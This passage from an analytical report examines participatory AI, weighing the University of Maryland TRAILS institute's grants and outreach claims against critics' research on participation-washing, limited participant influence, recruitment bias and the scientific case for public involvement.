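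Evaluation was also the theme of the institute's March 2026 conference, TRAILSCon. Shilton chaired a panel on how to involve a broad public in evaluating AI. The panelists came from NIST, Drexel University and the OWASP Foundation, a software security nonprofit, so the panel offered experts' views more than the public's. The next day, Shilton and Jordan Boyd-Graber, also of Maryland, ran a simulated game show meant to make participatory evaluation fun.

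TRAILS soon funded Boyd-Graber to create a game show for the public, according to the University of Maryland's *TRAILS Announces 11 Broader Impact Awards*. Teams will write questions, judge AI answers and compare what people and machines do well. This could be a good way to teach people when to trust AI. As with red teaming, it would improve the systems only if developers acted on the faults players find.

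### The grants and the 73% figure

TRAILS awarded 25 seed grants, worth about $3.45 million in total, between January 2024 and August 2026. It gave out just over $1.5 million in the first round, $685,000 in the second, about $750,000 in the third and about $515,000 in the fourth. The grants are meant to start projects that can then attract outside funding. Many are for technical or psychological research in which the public has no obvious part in design, such as work on faster AI for drones.

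In March 2026, TRAILS announced 11 Broader Impact Awards worth up to $25,000 each. Most fund education, including summer camps for high school students, training for librarians and workshops that show families how AI can help them seek special education services. Learning about AI puts people in a better position to influence it, but a summer camp doesn't give students a say in how companies or governments use it.

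According to TRAILS's *Outreach* page, the institute increased its "engagement" with stakeholder communities by 73% in two years and made parents, emergency managers, visual artists and others "active contributors to research". TRAILS doesn't say what it counted or what number it started from, so the figure could mean, for example, a rise from 15 community groups to 26 or from 1,500 people at public events to 2,600. The page also dates the first TRAILSCon to February 2024, but TRAILS (2025) calls an event at George Washington University "TRAILSCon 2025" and GW Today described the 2026 conference as the second. The 2024 date is probably a typing error, but it's another reason not to rely on the page for exact figures.

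Even a carefully defined count of contacts would not measure influence. The eleven people in the Be My AI study would add little to such a count, yet they identified specific faults that a developer could fix. Colombia's 73 responses would add more, but they had no visible effect on the roadmap. Counting the decisions that changed because of what participants said, and describing each one, would be more informative.

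Another of the Broader Impact Awards, "Exemplars of Participatory AI Success", may bring TRAILS closer to this. Shilton and Magana Arango will use it to develop measures of success for participatory projects, then apply them to projects in the TRAILS database and at other NSF-funded AI institutes.

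## How much influence participants have: critics and replies

Shilton and Magana Arango will have to consider how much influence participants have when they measure success, because critics of participatory AI doubt that influence most. These critics write about the field as a whole, but several of their points apply to TRAILS's work.

### Unpaid work and participation-washing

AI systems depend on many people who probably don't think of themselves as participants. They write the text that models learn from, label images for low pay, or supply data just by using a product. Sloane and colleagues call this "participation as work", according to *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (2026), a review of research on human-computer interaction by Lupetti, Zaga and Cila. Sloane and colleagues distinguish it from "participation as consultation", which usually means short workshops about specific features,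 and "participation as justice", which means long partnerships with communities to address structural harms. A company can rely on participation as work while advertising what it does as participation as justice.

Participation-washing means presenting a project as inclusive when participants had no real influence on it. Birhane and colleagues make the related point in *Power to the People?* (2022) that including people in a group doesn't mean they participate, because they may never vote, write or act.

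The labor objection applies to TRAILS's review of 95 projects, which counts crowdsourcing as a participatory method. It's hard to see how the editing that crowdworkers did for Google's SynthBio project differs from ordinary piecework. If everyone who edits training data is a participant, almost all AI is participatory and the word isn't much use.

Paying participants fairly, as Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues did in their study of Be My AI, answers part of the objection, but it also matters who sets the purpose of the work. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) describes a project that crowdsourced data for a worker-led campaign about wages set by algorithms. Handing over data is usually the least empowering kind of participation, but here it served the workers' own investigation.

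Neither remedy prevents participation-washing, since a developer can pay a panel well and then ignore it. Some researchers reply that even limited participation is better than none. Delgado, Yang and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners for *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), and one told them, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours". They disagree that limited participation is better than none, because a token exercise can exploit participants or replace a more serious one. Arnstein's neighborhood council, for example, signed a proposal for a nearly useless service center, which gave officials signatures they would not otherwise have had.

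### Consultation without decisions

Delgado and colleagues also analyzed 80 papers, mostly from computing conferences, in which researchers described using participatory methods to design an AI system. To compare them, they drew on nine traditions of participation and built a scale with four levels:

- **Consult:** people state their preferences, for example by ranking policies.
- **Include:** people discuss options that someone else has defined.
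- **Collaborate:** people help create the designs under consideration.
- **Own:** people shape the process and decide the outcome.

They applied the scale separately to four questions: why participation is needed, what participants can influence, who is involved, and what form participation takes. A project can therefore score high on one and low on another, which Arnstein's single ladder doesn't show. WeBuildAI, for example, let participants influence the model itself, but largely by choosing between pairs of organizations that the researchers had made up.

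Most of the 80 projects were at the consulting end.

| What happened | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants gave input on the user interface | 80 |
| Project leads chose the participants | 74 |
| Researchers asked for preferences or values, for example in surveys or role-play | 68 |
| Researchers went back to the same participants | 18 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
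| Participants gave input on the model, such as its features or objective | 8 |
| Community members took part throughout the project | 3 |
| Participants could rule out AI | 0 |

The zero is weaker evidence than it seems because Delgado and colleagues included only papers about designing an AI system. If a community had talked researchers out of using AI, the project probably wouldn't have been in the sample. The other low numbers are harder to dismiss, though the sample may have missed projects published only in journals or policy reports.

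The interviews help explain these numbers. Industry researchers had to fit participation around management's targets, and academics needed to publish quickly and find funding. Several wanted to give participants more power but didn't think they had the time or authority. All 12 interviewees had written papers in the sample, and none was interviewed as a participant, so the study doesn't show whether participants wanted a larger role.

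Researchers often saved time by using proxies, such as teachers in place of children or actors in place of patients. WeBuildAI used both human stand-ins and trained models that voted on people's behalf. Such models can go out of date. One interviewee, who had built a system for allocating resources, found that people's priorities changed even while they were answering the training questions. Retraining the models would help, but would take some of the time the proxies were meant to save.

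Generative AI has made proxies even easier to create. *Do Androids Dream of Lived Experience?*, a viewpoint by three specialists in patient involvement and a member of the public, criticizes the use of the platform Panelyze to create fictional patients, warning that this could distort or replace what real patients would say. Researchers can hold simulated discussions with the fictional patients and produce plain-English summaries without involving any real ones. WeBuildAI's models were at least based on identifiable people, who could look at them and object.

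Even AI research concerned with justice may seldom share power with participants. Lupetti and colleagues searched for papers that mentioned participatory AI and had both "design" and "justice" in the abstract, and narrowed the 202 results down to 26. Five of these described or argued for partnerships with shared power. Lupetti and colleagues say that the majority leaned toward "informing", an exchange of information between researchers and participants, but they cite only 10 papers for this, which makes it the largest group but not a majority. Two of those 10 are also among the four papers that they praise for truly equal partnerships, so it is hard to treat "informing" as a measure of low influence.

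Lupetti and colleagues also write that most participatory AI is "performative". They cite Delgado and colleagues and Sloane and colleagues for this, so their claim doesn't independently confirm the earlier finding.

The two reviews seem to disagree about when people get involved. Eighteen of the 26 justice papers focus on defining the problem, while participants helped to shape the purpose of only 8 of Delgado and colleagues' 80 projects. This is partly because Lupetti and colleagues counted papers that only recommend early participation. Mushkani's atlas also has many projects at this stage, but he chose them for their documented influence. Early involvement clearly happens, but it looks uncommon in ordinary AI design research. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) likewise complains that participation typically starts after someone else has defined the problem and what would count as success.

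In medicine, too, participants tend to influence the interface more than the model. *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a review of tools that help clinicians make decisions, reports 6 studies in which clinical professionals helped identify variables for training the model. It cites about 20 that used participation to develop explanations and displays. Doctors and nurses aren't especially powerless, so low status can't be the only reason that participants rarely influence the model. The technical difficulty probably matters too.

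The best defense of consultation is that it is enough for some purposes. Delgado and colleagues don't think every project should hand ownership to participants. Blind users, for example, didn't need a vote on Be My AI's design to point out its faults. But a developer who claims to give people a say needs to tell them in advance which decisions they can change.

### Who gets asked

Influence also depends on who is recruited, and researchers usually decide that. Kim and colleagues studied recruitment in 37 AI projects and interviewed five AI researchers. The projects mostly recruited people who would use the system or create and label its data. This can leave out the people the system makes decisions about, such as patients when the tool is for hospital staff.

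Researchers most often recruited through organizations, and all five interviewees relied heavily on personal contacts. Cold calls were less dependable. One interviewee's colleague emailed dozens of local nonprofits but got no collaborations. Another interviewee still made cold calls because otherwise "you're just talking to the same people". This researcher suspected that some groups didn't reply because they distrusted universities, sometimes because of what a university had already done to their community.

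Researchers could find it hard to include a group even when they knew it was missing. One left out a group because logistical obstacles, such as ethics approval, might have added years to the study. The researcher later thought that even a small, biased sample would have been better than nothing.

Kim and colleagues recommend building long-term relationships with communities. Researchers can volunteer with local groups, and senior academics can maintain partnerships so that new students don't have to start from scratch. Communities may then bring their own problems to researchers, which would also help address the complaint that participation starts too late.

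But a team that relies on one trusted partner will mostly hear from that partner's members. Some deliberative assemblies avoid this by choosing people at random, but a random sample of the public might not include any blind people who use an image-description app. A trusted partner is probably better for learning what a particular community needs, but its members' views are a poor basis for claims about what "the public" or "all Americans" want.

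Researchers can also say whom they left out and why, as WeBuildAI's did. Kim and colleagues found that many projects documented too little to show how they had recruited people. They acknowledge that they interviewed no community groups themselves and found their interviewees by contacting ten researchers they already knew of. Their sample has the same weakness as the TRAILS review's, since they stopped searching once they found no new categories.

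### General-purpose models and saying no

A general-purpose language model has no known set of stakeholders, unlike a food charity in Pittsburgh with its donors, drivers and pantries. Such models give feedback to health workers in Kano and read out microwave panels to blind people, and no single workshop could represent everyone they affect.

According to Lupetti and colleagues, this creates a conflict because participatory design depends on knowledge of a particular place, while developers want a foundation model, a large model that others adapt for many uses, to work everywhere. They call the resulting limit on how far the public can shape AI the "participatory ceiling", a term from Suresh and colleagues. A community might choose how to measure a model's performance, but Delgado and colleagues doubted that participatory methods would also work for decisions about the structure and purpose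 of the largest models.

Companies also have reasons to stop at consultation, since they can profit from learning what their customers want without letting them decide anything. In *Going public* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, studied participation in commercial AI labs. Delgado and colleagues cite the study for the argument that participation can improve profits. Kim and colleagues cite it as one of several studies in which people working in companies wanted clearer guidance and incentives.

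More recent proposals try to make participation work at a larger scale. Jessica Dai (2026), in *Who is the public?*, suggests turning people's experiences with AI into evaluations that could influence important decisions. The approach doesn't require a small group to speak for everyone, and enough reports might reveal a fault that affects only some users. But the people who control AI still have to act on the results. Dai, who ran a small conference on the subject at Berkeley in August 2026, writes about "fundamental limitations" as well as open problems.

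*Experimental Publics*, a paper on public red teaming of generative AI, distinguishes "instrumental" feedback from "deliberative" feedback. Roughly, instrumental feedback helps developers find faults, while deliberative feedback is debate about what a system ought to do. Collecting fault reports from a million people is much easier than holding a considered debate among them, so people giving feedback at that scale will tend to help improve a product without questioning its purpose.

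A better answer to the problem of scale may be to involve people when an organization applies a general model to a particular use. A hospital or city can identify the people its use of the model will affect. It can also limit that use, change the model's instructions or decide not to use the model. Those people would still have no control over how the developer trained the model, but many of the decisions that affect them happen locally.

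It could also give them a chance to say no. Delgado and colleagues heard that discussions with stakeholders often covered how to deploy AI, not whether to. The TRAILS robotic pets project seems to have started similarly, with the robot already chosen.

People do sometimes resist or turn down a system. In San Diego, researchers worked with a coalition of community organizations concerned about "smart" streetlights, which collected data in public places. According to Lupetti and colleagues, the researchers held a "Slightly Dystopian" hackathon to mock up possible uses of the data. The mock-ups were useful mainly for helping the coalition show residents what was wrong with the city's use of data. One of Kim and colleagues' interviewees built an algorithm with a nonprofit center, which then chose not to use it in its daily work. The center could refuse because it controlled whether to adopt the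 algorithm, whereas the coalition had to rely on political pressure.

Developers could fairly object that a workshop of eleven people has no authority to veto a product that millions might want. This is a good reason to leave such vetoes to elected governments, or to organizations deciding for themselves, but it doesn't justify hiding the option from the workshop's participants, who may have the best arguments for a veto.

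### The scientific case for participation

Megan Price, who directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), has met a different doubt. In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear*, Price writes that many scientists and AI developers think involving affected communities is ethically right but fear that it will make the science worse. Matias and Price (2025), in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, argue that it can make the science better. They name five parts of an evaluation that the public can improve, which HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) explains:

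1. **Equipoise:** People who disagree or are uncertain commit to a shared study and agree to accept its result.
2. **Measurement:** Participants check that a number stands for the right thing. Health care costs are easy to track, but they can fall because sick people have stopped going to the doctor.
3. **Explanation:** People help to work out why a system produces the results it does.
4. **Inference:** Participants help to correct bias in the conclusions that researchers draw from data. HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union learned this from studying the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which child welfare officials in Pennsylvania used. They found that it unfairly labeled certain families "high risk".
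5. **Interpretation:** Affected communities help to explain what the findings mean.

The most detailed example is about measurement. For a long time, the Chicago Police Department published only its own summaries of complaints against officers. The Invisible Institute, a Chicago journalism organization, sued, and in 2020 a judge ordered the release of the complaints themselves. The institute organized hundreds of volunteers to read and categorize them. Data scientists from the institute and HRDAG then trained a model on the volunteers' categories and used it to sort the larger collection.

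Volunteers found accounts of sexual assault that the police had summarized as something more routine, such as an inappropriate search. A model trained on the police summaries would have learned to make the same mistake. The volunteers also noticed how often people complained that the police had failed to respond to missing persons reports. This led to a separate investigation, which won a Pulitzer Prize.

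Matias and Price address common worries about subjectivity, reliability, general knowledge and practical logistics, drawing on earlier participatory science and on cases from health care, policing and social media. The Chicago project suggests possible answers. The volunteers' categories were subjective, but so were the official ones, and the police had an interest in how serious the complaints looked. The categories might not suit another city, but researchers there could use the same method to check official records. The model made the work more practical because volunteers didn't have to read everything. They still did a lot of unpaid work, though for a cause they had chosen and not to improve a company's product.

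This is strong evidence that participation can improve a measurement, but less direct evidence about evaluating AI, because the Chicago research used a model to scrutinize the police and did not scrutinize the model itself. Price's conclusion that "the data are clear" also goes too far. Price and Matias hoped to show that participation strengthens AI science, and they drew partly on their own projects. A stronger test would run the same evaluation with and without public involvement and compare the errors each version found.

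Few researchers seem to collect even the basic evidence. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools*, a review of participatory projects in cancer care, reports that few studies explicitly evaluated fairness, transparency, accountability or trust. Most measured outcomes such as usability and whether people found a tool acceptable, which are useful to know but don't show whether the tool is fair or correct.

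### Where TRAILS stands

TRAILS has more ties to these critics than its publicity suggests. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* has four authors. Two were at Cornell, a TRAILS member, and a third, Michael Madaio, spoke at the institute's 2026 conference. Sheena Erete, who has a TRAILS grant to study AI literacy, co-wrote *Power and Public Participation in AI* (2023), which adapts Arnstein's ladder to AI. Matias, who argues for participation on scientific grounds, is also at Cornell.

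Magana Arango and Shilton themselves accept several of the objections, including those about cost and undocumented influence. They call the link between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven", which is a fair description of the evidence. Matias and Price's cases support the claim that participants know things developers and evaluators don't. The cases are much weaker evidence that developers will act on that knowledge, and the 80 projects in Delgado and colleagues' study give some reason to doubt that they will.

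The review is weaker on labor and refusal. It treats crowdwork as participation without separating people who shape a system from people who only supply work for it. Its lifecycle ends with a decision about whether to adopt the system, but the review lists nothing that developers could do differently after hearing from people at that stage, even though stopping is an obvious option.
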